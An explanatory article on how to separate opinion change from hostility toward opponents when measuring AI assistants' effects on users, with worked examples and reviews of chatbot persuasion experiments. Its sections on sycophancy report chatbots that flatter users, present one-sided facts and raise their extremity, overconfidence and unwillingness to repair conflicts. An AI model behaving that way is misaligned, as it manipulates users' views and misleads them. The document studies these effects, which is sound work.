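# Separating opinion change from hostility when measuring AI assistants' effects on users

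## Two kinds of polarization

A conversation about politics with an AI assistant such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini can change what a user thinks about an issue and how the user feels about people on the other side. Political scientists found both effects in surveys of voters long before chatbots existed, and they study them as issue polarization and affective polarization.

Dana, an invented user, thinks her country should admit more immigrants. She rates her support for that policy at 70 on a scale from 0 to 100. She rates her feeling toward people who want fewer immigrants at 40 on a scale from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). She then talks to an assistant for ten minutes about wages, housing and border rules, and gives both ratings again. Four results are possible.

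| Result | Support for admitting more immigrants | Warmth toward people who want fewer |
|---|---|---|
| Opinion moves | 70 → 85 | 40 → 40 |
| Feeling moves | 70 → 70 | 40 → 25 |
| Both move | 70 → 85 | 40 → 25 |
| Neither moves | 70 → 70 | 40 → 40 |

Opinion alone might move if the assistant gave Dana figures on labor shortages that were new to her and left her opponents out of it. Feeling alone might move if the assistant offered no argument she had not already accepted, but described those opponents as bigots. Either number can also go the other way: Dana may drop to 55 on the policy, or warm to 55 toward the people who reject it. (A drop below 50 would complicate matters, because the people in the warmth question would then be on her own side.)

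Dana's 70 is an *opinion*, the position a person states on an issue, a candidate or a factual claim. An *attitude* is the lasting evaluation, for or against, behind it. Researchers cannot observe the attitude, so they take the stated opinion as a sign of it. Psychologists speak of attitudes toward groups as well as policies, which is one reason "attitude change" is ambiguous on its own.

The people Dana counts as her own side are her *ingroup*, and the people she counts as the other side are her *outgroup*. She divides people by their position on the issue, but most US research defines the groups by party. A Democrat's outgroup is then Republicans, including those who agree with that Democrat about immigration.

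*Issue polarization* is how far apart a population's positions on an issue are. Opinion change can increase or decrease it. If the people who want fewer immigrants stand at 30 on Dana's scale, a 15-point move from 70 to 85 widens the distance between her and them, while a 15-point move from 70 to 55 narrows it. *Affective polarization* is the difference between a person's warmth toward their own side and their warmth toward the other. If Dana rates her ingroup at 75 throughout and a conversation lowers her rating of the outgroup from 40 to 25, her affective polarization rises from 35 points to 50. *Hostility*, meaning negative feeling toward the outgroup, is only part of affective polarization, since a person can also become more affectively polarized by growing fonder of their own side.

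### How political science came to separate them

For a long time, "polarization" meant only the distance between positions. Leininger, Grünewald and Buntfuß (2024), in *Ideological and Affective Polarization in Multiparty Systems*, trace that usage to Giovanni Sartori's 1976 work on party systems, after which most researchers placed parties or voters on a line from left to right and measured how far apart they were.

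Researchers using this approach in the United States agreed that politicians had moved apart but disagreed about ordinary voters. "Maximalists" such as Alan Abramowitz pointed out that the average distance between where Democrats and Republicans placed themselves ideologically had nearly doubled between 1972 and 2004, even among non-activists. "Minimalists" such as Morris Fiorina answered that the typical citizen was still a centrist on most issues, and that much of the apparent change was *sorting*, meaning that people's party and views had come to match more often.

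Sorting can move two parties' average positions far apart without changing anyone's opinion. Suppose that of a hundred voters, fifty want more immigration and fifty want less, and each party has twenty-five of each kind. The parties' average positions are identical. If voters keep their views but switch parties until all who want more immigration are Democrats and all who want less are Republicans, the averages will be far apart.

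In *Affect, Not Ideology*, Iyengar, Sood and Lelkes (2012) proposed another way to study polarization, by asking how partisans felt about each other. They drew on work from the early 1970s by Henri Tajfel and other social psychologists, who had shown that people favor their own group even when the groups are based on something as trivial as a tendency to overestimate the number of dots. If membership alone is enough to produce bad feeling toward outsiders, hostility between parties can grow without any increase in disagreement.

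Survey data fitted that idea. On the feeling thermometer, respondents rate a group from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Partisans had rated their own party at around 70 for three decades, but their rating of the other party had fallen by about 15 points since 1988, to just above 30 in 2008. For comparison, Republicans gave gay men and lesbians an average rating of 42.

Answers to a question about marriage pointed the same way. In 1960, about one partisan in twenty said they would be displeased if a son or daughter married a supporter of the other party. In 2010, 49% of Republicans and 33% of Democrats said such a marriage would make them unhappy. The comparison is rough because the 1960 interviews were face to face and offered "no difference" as an answer, while the later surveys ran online with different wording. Iyengar and colleagues concede that the true change may be somewhat smaller. Still,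 the wording effect would have to be very large to explain the whole increase.

They then checked whether this hostility simply followed disagreement. In surveys from 1988 and 2004, partisans' views on government spending and social welfare only modestly predicted how much more warmly they rated their own party than the other. Their views on abortion, gay rights and gender equality did not predict it. The researchers concluded that policy views and party feeling "tap distinct forms of polarization". This is an inference from correlations, and other political scientists dispute how much of the hostility is really policy disagreement.

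Later work kept the distinction. Mason (2015) described an electorate that "may agree on many things, but nonetheless cannot get along". In their review of the field, *The Origins and Consequences of Affective Polarization in the United States*, Iyengar, Lelkes and colleagues (2019) argued that the question of how far voters' opinions had diverged could stay open, because people can dislike the other party without holding extreme views. They also cited work by Matthew Levendusky and Neil Malhotra as evidence that affective polarization can increase in some settings while ideological divisions shrink. This clearly separates the two, since a single cause would normally push both in the same direction.

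Partisans' feelings toward the other party have cooled considerably further since 2008. In the University of Arizona's charts of the American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey, partisans' average warmth toward their own party was 70.7 in 1978 and 70.1 in 2024, while their warmth toward the other party fell from 48.0 to 20.6. The gap between the two ratings grew from 22.7 points to 49.5, practically all of it because of the drop in warmth toward the other party.

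Americans have come to disagree more, as well as to dislike each other more. David Young and colleagues at the University of Cambridge analyzed more than 35,000 survey responses from 1988 to 2024. They grouped respondents by how alike their answers were rather than by party, so people who switched parties could not affect the result. According to the press release, *Political division in the US surged from 2008 onwards, study suggests* (2026), divisions over issues grew by 64% from 1988, and almost all of that growth came after 2008. The thermometer ratings in the 2012 article stop in 2008, so they cover a period when opinions had not yet moved very much. Schmidt, Carmines and Sniderman (2025) add in *The Political Dynamics of Partisan Polarization* that only some Democrats and Republicans have polarized across a whole range of policies.

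Both kinds of polarization have risen in the United States. They can still be different things, just as height and weight are different even though both increase as children grow. But because both have risen, the long-run trends alone cannot show how independent they are.

The evidence also comes mostly from the United States. In 2008, 27% of Republicans and 20% of Democrats said they would be upset if their child married someone from the other party, compared with 10% of Conservative and 19% of Labour supporters in Britain. Leininger and colleagues warn against assuming that US findings hold in countries with many parties, where researchers must decide which parties count as the other side before measuring hostility toward it.

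### From surveys to experiments

With AI assistants, the question is about single conversations rather than decades of public opinion. Van Green's *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (2026) reports that 8% of US adults, or roughly twenty million people, were using chatbots to find information about that year's elections, based on a Pew Research Center survey of 5,273 adults conducted between October 12 and 18, 2026. The share depends on how the question is asked, and the Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) cites estimates of up to 40%.

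Comparing these people with everyone else would not show the chatbots' effects on them, because the two groups were different to begin with. According to the news report *Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026), 11% of adults under 50 in the same Pew survey used chatbots this way, compared with 4% of older adults. Comparing users with non-users would therefore partly mean comparing younger people with older ones.

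A *randomized experiment* deals with this by assigning people to conversations at random. Suppose researchers recruit 1,000 people and randomly choose 500 to discuss immigration with an assistant. The other 500, the *control group*, talk to the same assistant about house plants. Their answers show what would have happened without the political conversation.

*Before-and-after measurement* means that everyone answers the questions both before and after the conversation period. If average support for admitting more immigrants rises from 60 to 66 in the immigration group and from 60 to 61 in the control group, the conversation accounts for five of the six points, since one point would have come anyway.

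Whether five points is a lot depends on how widely people's answers vary. *Effect size d* takes this into account by dividing the difference between the groups by the standard deviation, the usual measure of spread. With a standard deviation of 25 points,

d = (6 − 1) / 25 = 0.2.

The same calculation works for feelings. If warmth toward the outgroup falls by five points in the immigration group and by one in the control group, and the standard deviation is 20, then d = (−5 + 1) / 20 = −0.2. The conversation has moved opinion and feeling equally far relative to how much people differ on each. Whether the two shifts matter equally cannot be determined statistically.

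Any such number has two limits. The first is chance. With 500 people in each group, the 95% margin of error on d is about 0.12 either way, or less if people's first answers predict their second ones well, so there could be a small real effect even if the measured effect is zero. The second is that d describes an average. Nobody can observe what Dana would have answered had she talked about house plants, and the average would also be zero if half the users grew colder and the other half grew warmer by the same amount.

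Suppose that evaluators test four assistants, one for each row of Dana's table, and that every effect that exists has a size of 0.2. Evaluators who record only opinions will get the same result for the assistant that only persuades users as for the one that also makes them more hostile. They will also conclude that the assistant that only increases hostility is harmless, because its result matches that of the assistant that does nothing. Evaluators who record only hostility will detect the increases in hostility but miss the persuasion.

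A single "polarization" score that averages the two outcomes does no better. It gives the same 0.1 to an assistant that changes users' opinions without making them more hostile and to one that makes them more hostile without changing their opinions. A developer would need to respond to these cases differently. When an assistant has only changed opinions, the developer would check whether its arguments were accurate and fairly chosen, and if they were, there may be nothing to fix. When it has only made users think worse of their neighbors, the fault is probably in how it talks about people, and checking its facts about immigration may never reveal that.

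## Opinion change and how AI persuasion studies count it

Researchers can calculate several measures of opinion change from the same before-and-after ratings, although Dana's table distinguished only between change and no change. A conversation may have a large effect on one measure and none on another. For example, people who say that chatbots "polarize" their users may mean that individual views get stronger or that two groups' views move further apart, and one can happen without the other.

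### Four measures of opinion change

A user's rating of a policy is x before the conversation and y after it, on the same 0–100 scale as Dana's. A rating of 50 means the user neither supports nor opposes the policy.

*Signed movement* is how far the user moved toward the side the assistant argued for:

signed movement = s × (y − x)

Here s is +1 if the assistant argued for the policy and −1 if it argued against it. A user who goes from 70 to 60 after hearing arguments against the policy has a signed movement of +10. A user who goes from 70 to 75 after hearing the same arguments has a signed movement of −5. Researchers usually mean signed movement when they refer to persuasion.

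*Attitude extremity* is the distance of a stated position from the midpoint of its scale, whichever side it is on. It changes by

change in extremity = |y − 50| − |x − 50|

The vertical bars mean absolute value, so ratings of 30 and 70 are equally extreme. Some researchers call this quantity issue polarization, even though it describes how extreme one person's view is, and everyone around that person may share the view.

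The *gap between groups* is closer to the usual meaning of issue polarization. Take two groups, A and B, such as the supporters of two parties, and write x̄ and ȳ for a group's average rating before and after:

change in gap = |ȳ(A) − ȳ(B)| − |x̄(A) − x̄(B)|

Nobody can calculate this for a single user. It also depends on how the researcher draws the groups.

*Certainty* needs a question of its own, such as "How sure are you of your view?", answered from 0 to 100. If c is the answer,

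change in certainty = c(after) − c(before)

If Dana stayed at exactly 70 on immigration but went from fairly unsure to quite sure, her signed movement and her change in extremity would both be zero.

In a hypothetical example, six users talk to an assistant that argues for admitting more immigrants. The first three start out opposed and the other three in favor.

| User | Before | After | Signed movement | Change in extremity | Change in certainty |
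|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 20 | 40 | +20 | −20 | −10 |
| Ben | 25 | 45 | +20 | −20 | −10 |
| Carl | 30 | 50 | +20 | −20 | −10 |
| Eva | 60 | 80 | +20 | +20 | +20 |
| Finn | 65 | 85 | +20 | +20 | +20 |
| Gus | 70 | 90 | +20 | +20 | +20 |
| Average | 45 | 65 | +20 | 0 | +5 |

Everyone has moved 20 points in the same direction, which is a lot of persuasion. Average extremity has not changed, because the opponents moved toward the midpoint and the supporters moved away from it by the same amount. The gap between the two camps is also still 40 points (65 − 25 before, 85 − 45 now).

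In the second example, the assistant argues against each user's initial view. The groups are two parties, each with one member who disagrees with the rest.

| User | Party | Before | After | Signed movement | Change in extremity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hana | A | 90 | 75 | +15 | −15 |
| Ivan | A | 85 | 70 | +15 | −15 |
| Jo | A | 5 | 35 | +30 | −30 |
| Kim | B | 10 | 25 | +15 | −15 |
| Lee | B | 15 | 30 | +15 | −15 |
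| Mia | B | 95 | 65 | +30 | −30 |
| Average | | 50 | 50 | +20 | −20 |

Average extremity has halved, from 40 to 20. But party A still averages 60 and party B still averages 40, so the gap between the parties is still 20 points. In party A, Hana and Ivan came down by a total of 30 points and Jo went up by 30. The reverse happened in party B.

Extremity can fall on both sides of the issue without narrowing the gap between the parties, because each party contains people from both sides. If the groups were instead the people on each side of the issue, and nobody crossed the midpoint, the gap would equal the sum of the two groups' average extremity (in the first table, 25 + 15 = 40 before the conversation). The gap would then narrow whenever extremity fell in both groups.

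Average signed movement is +20 in both tables. A researcher who reported only this average would describe the two conversations as equally persuasive and could not tell that one left people as extreme as before while the other made them more moderate.

All four measures also need a control group, especially extremity, because someone who answers 100 can only give the same answer or a lower one the next time. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) asked supporters of the Canadian politician Mark Carney how likely they were to vote, before and after they talked to a chatbot that promoted him. Those who started below 100% became 5.4 points more likely to vote, while those who started at 100% became 1.2 points less likely. The pro-Carney chatbot probably didn't cause that drop. The researchers attributed a similar drop in their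 Polish data to *regression to the mean*, the tendency of unusually high or low answers to be less extreme when the question is asked again. Without a control group, that tendency could be mistaken for moderation.

### Agreement with policy statements

Most of the large AI persuasion experiments report signed movement. The biggest study is *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025). Its three experiments included 76,977 adults in the UK, and 19 language models tried to persuade participants of a position on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a series of statements on a 0–100 scale before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers compared the average rating afterward with that of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

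A March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o moved agreement by 11.8 points, while GPT-4.5 moved it by 10.5 and xAI's Grok-3 by 9.1. Models told to supply facts and evidence moved people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as they could. Each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with roughly 0.3 points more persuasion.

The researchers fixed each model's position in advance, and some participants will already have agreed with it. The 12-point average change could therefore have come from supporters becoming more extreme, as in the first table above, or from only opponents moving, which would have brought the two sides closer together. Distinguishing between these would require splitting the results by participants' initial opinions.

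*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a later experiment, offers part of that split. It compared AI systems with human persuaders on ten UK policy questions. The researchers measured opinion before and after by averaging three 0–100 agreement items, which is steadier than using a single item because random errors partly cancel out. Relative to a control group that chatted with an AI about a neutral topic, AI persuaders moved people by 13.9 points across the first two studies. Randomly chosen members of the public moved them by 4.7 points and elite competitive debaters by 8.3, even though the debaters had chosen the issues and done about eight hours of paid research. AI lost its lead only when the researchers made it write messages as short and as slowly as a human.

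Of the participants who opposed the position at the start, 48% supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to human persuaders, depending on the group. That is an impressive amount of persuasion, but these percentages don't measure whether people's views became more or less extreme. Someone who moves from 40 to 60 has changed sides but is exactly as extreme as before. Someone who moves from 10 to 55 is much less extreme, and someone who moves from 45 to 70 is more extreme.

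The researchers also asked participants about the partner they had just talked to, for instance how much they had enjoyed the conversation and whether they had felt understood. For some participants, these questions measured feelings about a partner who had argued the opposing view. But a person can like one courteous opponent and still dislike the people who hold that view in general. The study's main text and methods describe no question about those people.

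The September 2026 follow-up bears on whether participants changed their minds or merely gave the answer they thought the researchers wanted. Five to ten months after the conversations, 2,782 people rated the same statements again. Among them, AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. Hackenburg and colleagues argue that politeness toward researchers is unlikely to last for months, which is a good reason to think that some of the change was real. It is weaker evidence about the other 11 points, since people may have changed their minds and then changed back, or never changed them at all. In the 2025 study, 36–42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month, so perhaps much of the effect fades.

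### Asking only afterward

Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026), in *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, studied a situation closer to everyday use, in which nobody tells the AI to persuade anyone. According to Dolan (2026), in *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs*, 1,912 people chosen to resemble the US population read short summaries of two little-known events: the Seattle General Strike of 1919 and the 1968 student protests that demanded more academic representation for minorities. Some read Wikipedia's account. Others read a GPT-4o summary written either in response to a neutral request or with a liberal or conservative slant. All the AI summaries were factually accurate.

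Participants then gave their opinions on labor strikes and on using school curricula to advance social justice. The researchers scored the answers from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal). The average was 3.47 after Wikipedia and 3.57 after the neutral GPT-4o summary. This 0.1-point difference equals 2.5 points on a scale from 0 to 100, and it came from reading two short texts.

Because the researchers assigned the texts at random, they did not need a "before" rating to estimate the average effect, but they would need one to calculate how any individual's extremity changed. The group averages don't show whether the summaries made people more extreme, even though 3.57 is farther from the midpoint of 3 than 3.47 is, because an average can be close to the midpoint when individual ratings are far from it. If half the readers answered 1 and the other half 5, the average would be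 3 and every reader would be at an extreme.

The slanted summaries show why studies should report the gap between groups separately. Both versions persuaded people in the intended direction. The liberal version moved liberals, moderates and conservatives alike, much as in the first table above. The conservative version mostly moved people who already leaned conservative, so only that version seems likely to have widened the disagreement between groups.

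### Extremity and certainty

Attitude extremity is the most prominent result in research on *sycophantic* chatbots, which flatter users and agree with them too readily. In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments with 3,285 people, covering four political topics and four language models. Some participants talked to a chatbot that validated their views and others to one that challenged them. According to Tech Policy Press' *What Research Says About AI Sycophancy*, participants first stated, for example, how much they supported gun control and how certain they were about it.

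Brief conversations with the flattering chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain. The disagreeable chatbots had the opposite effect on both. The researchers traced these changes to the one-sided facts that the flattering chatbots presented, while the validation explained why people enjoyed those chatbots more.

This is largely the same phenomenon as the persuasion in the *Science* paper, measured in different units. A flattering chatbot argues for the user's own side. If a supporter of gun control goes from 70 to 80 after talking to it, signed movement and the change in extremity are both +10. A disagreeable chatbot argues for the other side, so if it persuades the same user to go from 70 to 60, signed movement is again +10, but the change in extremity is −10.

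Persuasion and extremity measures give different results when users cross the midpoint of the scale. If a disagreeable chatbot moves someone from 60 to 40 on a scale with a midpoint of 50, their opinion has changed by 20 points but is just as extreme as before. Studies that report only extremity will therefore tend to understate how much disagreeable chatbots persuade people with mild views.

Whether flattering chatbots polarize a whole population depends on who uses them. If people on both sides of an issue talk to chatbots that agree with them, both sides become more extreme and the gap grows. If mainly one side does, the gap still grows, but by less. Experiments like these measure how much each user's opinion changes, so estimating the effect on a country also requires data on actual use.

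Rathje and colleagues also found that flattering chatbots made people more inclined to rate themselves as better than average on traits such as intelligence and empathy. The abstract lists no result for feelings toward opponents, and these self-ratings are about the closest it comes to an attitude toward other people. But someone can think they are smarter than average without having any particular opinion of people who disagree with them on guns.

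### Candidate preference mixes opinion with feeling

Lin and colleagues ran what is probably the best-known experiment on chatbots and voting, published in *Nature*. Before the 2024 US presidential election, they randomly assigned 2,306 people to a chatbot that promoted either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Participants rated their preference from 0 (strongly for Harris) to 100 (strongly for Trump) before and after a three-round conversation. The result usually cited is that the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward Harris, roughly four times the average effect of political advertisements tested in 2016 and 2020 (Bailey and Torres, 2025, *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*).

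That number is for one camp and one chatbot. Across all participants, those who talked to the pro-Trump chatbot ended up 2.9 points closer to Trump than those who talked to the pro-Harris one, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.0 to 3.7. The researchers estimated that about a third of each person's initial change remained more than a month later. A simpler comparison of the two groups at that point found that 26% of the original difference remained, but it included too few people to rule out zero.

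A preference between two candidates counts as an opinion, but it is a peculiar one, because it is a comparison of two people, and feelings about either of them can move it. Suppose, for simplicity, that a voter feels warmth H toward Harris and T toward Trump, each from 0 to 100, and works out a preference as

preference = 50 + (T − H) / 2

A Trump voter with T = 80 and H = 20 is then at 80 on the preference scale. Suppose a pro-Harris chatbot brings this voter down to 76, a drop about as large as the real effect. Two simple explanations are that the voter warmed to Harris, with H rising from 20 to 28, or that the voter cooled on Trump, with T falling from 80 to 72. The voter has become less hostile to the other side's candidate only in the first case.

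The problem is worse for someone who already supports Harris. A voter with H = 80 and T = 20 starts with a preference of 20. If the chatbot makes Trump look worse and T falls to 12, the preference moves to 16. The scale records four points of persuasion, all of which are hostility toward the opposing candidate.

Before the conversation, the researchers asked participants how far their choice was a vote for their own candidate or against the other one. They also randomly assigned some people to talk about the policy issue that mattered most to them and others to talk about a personal quality such as integrity or charisma. The difference between the pro-Trump and pro-Harris chatbots was about 3.8 points in the policy conversations and 1.9 in the personality ones. This suggests that a good part of the shift came from what people think about issues, but doesn't prove it, because a voter who learns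 about a candidate's record on abortion may well come to feel differently about the candidate.

The chatbots also affected turnout intentions. Trump supporters became 2.6 points more likely to say they would vote after talking to the pro-Trump chatbot, and Harris supporters 2.4 points after talking to the pro-Harris one. Either enthusiasm for their own candidate or alarm about the other could have produced these increases.

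A change in someone's rating of a specific policy is easier to read as a change of opinion than a change in their rating of a candidate, because there is no rival candidate to dislike. In a further experiment in the same paper, 501 people rated their support for a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalize psychedelic drugs. Among those without strong views, the chatbots for and against the measure produced ratings 22.7 points apart. That is about eight times the difference for the presidential candidates, though people have probably thought less about psychedelics than about Donald Trump.

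This experiment's design also links persuasion to extremity. The researchers assigned strong opponents of the measure to either a chatbot that argued for it or a control conversation, and strong supporters to either a chatbot that argued against it or a control conversation. Relative to the control group, the opponents moved up by 14.8 points and the supporters moved down by 5.6. Both groups started near the ends of the scale, so most of that persuasion was probably moderation as well.

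### What happened to feelings about the other side

Lin and colleagues measured feelings about political groups and report them as secondary outcomes in the paper's supplement. In the US experiment, these feelings did not differ detectably between people who had talked to one chatbot and people who had talked to the other. Ratings of Democrats differed by 0.0 points and ratings of Republicans by 0.3, each with a margin of error of about one point. The same conversations moved candidate preference by 2.9 points.

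At first sight, this is a case of opinion moving while feelings stay the same. Three details complicate it.

The figures pool supporters of both candidates, and "Democrats" are the ingroup for about half of them. A chatbot could make one camp warmer toward the party and the other colder, and the average change could still be zero. The supplement provides some evidence against this, because the result hardly depended on how warmly people had rated the party beforehand. It should have depended on those ratings if the two camps had reacted in opposite ways.

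The study also had no neutral conversation for comparison. If both chatbots increased people's dislike of Democrats by five points, the difference between them would still be zero.

It is also unclear whom people rated. The supplement's tables refer to feelings toward Democrats and Republicans, but its description of the procedure lists feelings toward Harris and Trump among the questions asked after the conversation. A chatbot could easily improve someone's view of Harris without changing how they feel about millions of Democrats, so a null result would be much more surprising for Harris than for Democrats.

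The researchers ran similar experiments before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, and feelings did change in those experiments. The table gives the differences between the two opposing chatbots when they used their standard approach.

| Country | Shift in candidate preference | Difference in warmth toward the promoted side |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 2.9 | Democrats 0.0, Republicans 0.3 |
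| Canada | 10.0 | Liberals 2.2, Conservatives 3.9 |
| Poland | 9.9 | Trzaskowski voters 5.1, Nawrocki voters 4.5 |

In Canada, for instance, people rated Conservatives 3.9 points more warmly after talking to a chatbot that promoted the Conservative leader, Pierre Poilievre, than after talking to one that promoted Carney. The difference was larger among people who started out colder toward Conservatives, at about 6.8 points for someone whose initial rating was one standard deviation below average. This pattern may arise partly because people who already rate a party highly have little room to go higher. Still, it hints that the difference was not just Conservatives growing fonder of their own side.

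Persuading people to prefer a candidate may also make them friendlier toward that candidate's supporters, but the Canadian and Polish experiments can't confirm this because they, too, had no neutral conversation for comparison. In Canada, the pro-Poilievre chatbot may have warmed people to Conservatives, or the pro-Carney chatbot may have put them off. The results fit both explanations, though the first would mean less hostility toward Conservatives and the second would mean more.

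In some conversations, the researchers told the chatbots not to use facts and evidence. In Poland, this cut the shift in candidate preference from 9.9 points to 2.2, while the difference in warmth toward Nawrocki voters only fell from 4.5 to 3.8. This is weak evidence that facts change preferences and something else changes feelings, because the warmth estimates are imprecise and the Canadian result was different. In Canada, the same instruction cut the difference in warmth toward Liberals from 2.2 to 0.1.

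A few other experiments set out to measure both opinion change and hostility toward opponents. The persuasion studies covered here measure feelings about the other side only as a secondary question, if at all.

| Study | What people rated | When | Main number | Feelings toward opponents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | Harris or Trump, 0–100 | Before, after, and over a month later | 3.9 points toward Harris among likely Trump voters | Yes, in the supplement |
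| Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) | Agreement with political statements, 0–100 | Before, after, and one month later | 11.8 points for the March 2025 GPT-4o | None in the abstract |
| Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) | Agreement with policy positions, three items, 0–100 | Before, after, and 5–10 months later | 13.9 points for AI, 8.3 for elite debaters | None in the main text or methods |
| Rathje and colleagues | Support for a policy, and certainty | Before and after | Flattery raised extremity and certainty | None in the abstract |
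| Shu and colleagues | Views on strikes and curricula, 1–5 | After only | 3.57 against 3.47 | None in Dolan's account |

### Which outcomes are usual

These five studies are prominent but might be unrepresentative. Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025) provide a wider sample in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*. They searched for experiments that compared language models with human persuaders and found seven, with 17,422 participants and 12 separate estimates. Overall, they found no difference between AI and humans. Their search ended in May 2025, and the 2026 comparison with debaters and canvassers has since superseded that conclusion, but their list of outcomes is still useful.

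The researchers classify ten of the 12 estimates as measuring attitudes. Four of these measure attitude change on political topics, three measure support for a policy and one measures agreement with a claim from propaganda. The other two come from a study of vaccination messages and measure "perceived message effectiveness", or how persuasive people think a message is. A reader can find a message effective without changing their own opinion. Of the remaining two estimates, one measures people's intention to do something, and the other measures whether people taking a quiz chose the answer the persuader recommended. None of the 12 measures how people feel about a group of people.

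This probably exaggerates how rare such questions are. Hölbling and colleagues chose one outcome per experiment, preferring whichever came closest to an actual change in belief or behavior, so a thermometer rating among a study's secondary outcomes would not have been counted. The ratings in the *Nature* supplement could easily be left out this way. But the coding scheme also has no obvious place to record that people came away disliking their opponents more. Its three kinds of outcome are attitude, intention and behavior, and the attitudes are all about issues and messages.

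Some studies seem to fill this gap but do not. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), published in *Science*, reports three experiments with 2,405 people. In some of them, according to Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships*, participants read accounts of everyday conflicts, in the style of an online forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly, along with a flattering or critical AI response. A single flattering response made participants less willing to take responsibility and repair the conflict, and more convinced that they were in the right.

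The study measured participants' willingness to apologize to someone they had quarreled with, such as a roommate or relative. This is neither a political opinion nor an attitude toward an outgroup. Someone might still cite the result as evidence that chatbots make people hostile, because relations between people got worse. The greater conviction of being right does resemble the certainty that Rathje and colleagues measured. It is an open question whether flattery about a private quarrel and flattery about gun control have similar effects on how people see the other side. To answer it, a study would need to ask participants about the other side.

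Audits of political slant are even further from measuring opinion change. In an audit, such as the one from Princeton in November 2026, researchers question chatbots and analyze the answers, and the study may include no users whose opinions could change. Slanted answers may change opinions, so an audit can show where to look for an effect, but the size of that effect depends on the reader as well as the text. In the study of history summaries, everyone who read the conservative version was exposed to its slant, but it mostly changed the opinions of people who were already conservative.

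## How hostility toward the other side is measured

Researchers' questions about the other side do not all measure the same reaction. Dana, who wants more immigration, might dislike the people who want less of it, distrust them, think them immoral, avoid them or want them to suffer. These reactions often go together, but she could distrust her opponents and still be happy to live next door to one.

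| Reaction | What Dana might say | Instruments that reach it |
|---|---|---|
| Dislike | "I feel cold toward them." | Feeling thermometer |
| Distrust | "I don't expect them to be honest." | Trust items, some trait ratings |
| Moral condemnation | "They are bad people." | Items with words such as "evil", some trait ratings |
| Avoidance | "I wouldn't want one as a friend." | Social distance items, the offer of a real conversation |
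| Wish to harm | "I'd like to see them pay for this." | Questions about spiteful policies and violence |

The table has no row for money games because a person may keep money from an opponent for any of these reasons. *Measuring affective polarization* (2026), a review of the field, warns that seemingly harmless choices of measure can produce substantially different results.

### Warmth, traits and trust

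On the feeling thermometer, 50 is neither warm nor cold, so Dana's rating of 40 for people who want fewer immigrants indicates mild dislike, and a drop to 25 would indicate stronger dislike. The rating doesn't show why she dislikes them. She might think they are cruel, or she might just be tired of arguing with them.

The thermometer takes seconds to answer and works with any *target*, meaning the people or body that the question asks about. But ratings can't go below 0, and US partisans gave the other party an average of 20.6 in 2024, so many of them have little room to go lower. A chatbot that made these people more hostile might barely change the average.

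*Trait ratings* ask how well words describe a group. In *What Do We Measure When We Measure Affective Partisanship?* (Druckman and Levendusky, 2018), 2,224 Americans rated the parties on five favorable words (patriotic, intelligent, honest, open-minded, generous) and three unfavorable ones (hypocritical, selfish, mean). The score is the average favorable rating minus the average unfavorable rating. If Dana gives a party an average of 2 out of 5 on the favorable words and 4 on the unfavorable ones, her score is −2, meaning she thinks the unfavorable words describe the party better.

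The trait words cover several reactions. "Honest" is about trust, "selfish" is closer to a moral judgment, and "intelligent" is about ability. *Affective polarization in Europe* (Wagner, 2024) points out that trait ratings partly reflect stereotypes about a group's competence. Dana may think her opponents are clever and still detest them, so it helps to report the rating for each word as well as the total.

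*Trust items* typically ask how much people trust a party to do what is right. In the same 2017 survey, 47% of those asked about the other party's candidates and officials answered "almost never". The question suits parties better than a loose group, such as people who want fewer immigrants, because the members of such a group never act together. For a loose group, it makes more sense to ask people to rate a statement like "These people are not to be trusted" from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree".

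### Social distance

*Social distance* items measure how comfortable people would be having an opponent as a close friend, a neighbor or a son- or daughter-in-law. Americans look much less hostile on these items than on the thermometer. In Druckman and Levendusky's survey, 80% said they were somewhat or extremely comfortable being friends or neighbors with people from the other party, and only 5% said they would be extremely upset if their child married one.

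The social distance items also rank people differently from the other measures. Correlations between the thermometer, the traits and trust ranged from 0.52 to 0.63, where 1 is perfect agreement. Social distance correlated with each of the three at only 0.19 to 0.25, ignoring the sign. Druckman and Levendusky explain this with the psychologist Gordon Allport's account of prejudice, in which bad feeling comes before reluctance to interact, and many people have the bad feeling without the reluctance.

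Researchers have concluded that social distance is a poor general-purpose measure of affective polarization. One reason is that people asked about a friend from the other party tend to imagine someone who wants to talk about politics, which many people would find tiresome in a friend from any party. But an evaluator who wants to know whether a chatbot makes users avoid their neighbors has to ask about avoidance, because feeling thermometer ratings are a weak guide to it.

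### Money and conversation

People can express hostility in a survey without giving anything up, so some researchers also look at behavior. In a *dictator game*, the researcher gives a participant a sum of money, say $10, and reveals another person's politics. The participant decides how much to give that person, who has no say, and the researcher records the amount.

If Dana gives an opponent $3, she may be hostile or merely stingy, so the researcher also needs to know what she gives an ally. If she gives the ally $5, the gap is $2, but it could come from generosity toward her own side rather than hostility toward the other. Adding a third recipient, whose politics she doesn't know, would help to separate the two. If she gives that person $4, she has given the ally $1 more and the opponent $1 less than she gives someone whose side is unknown.

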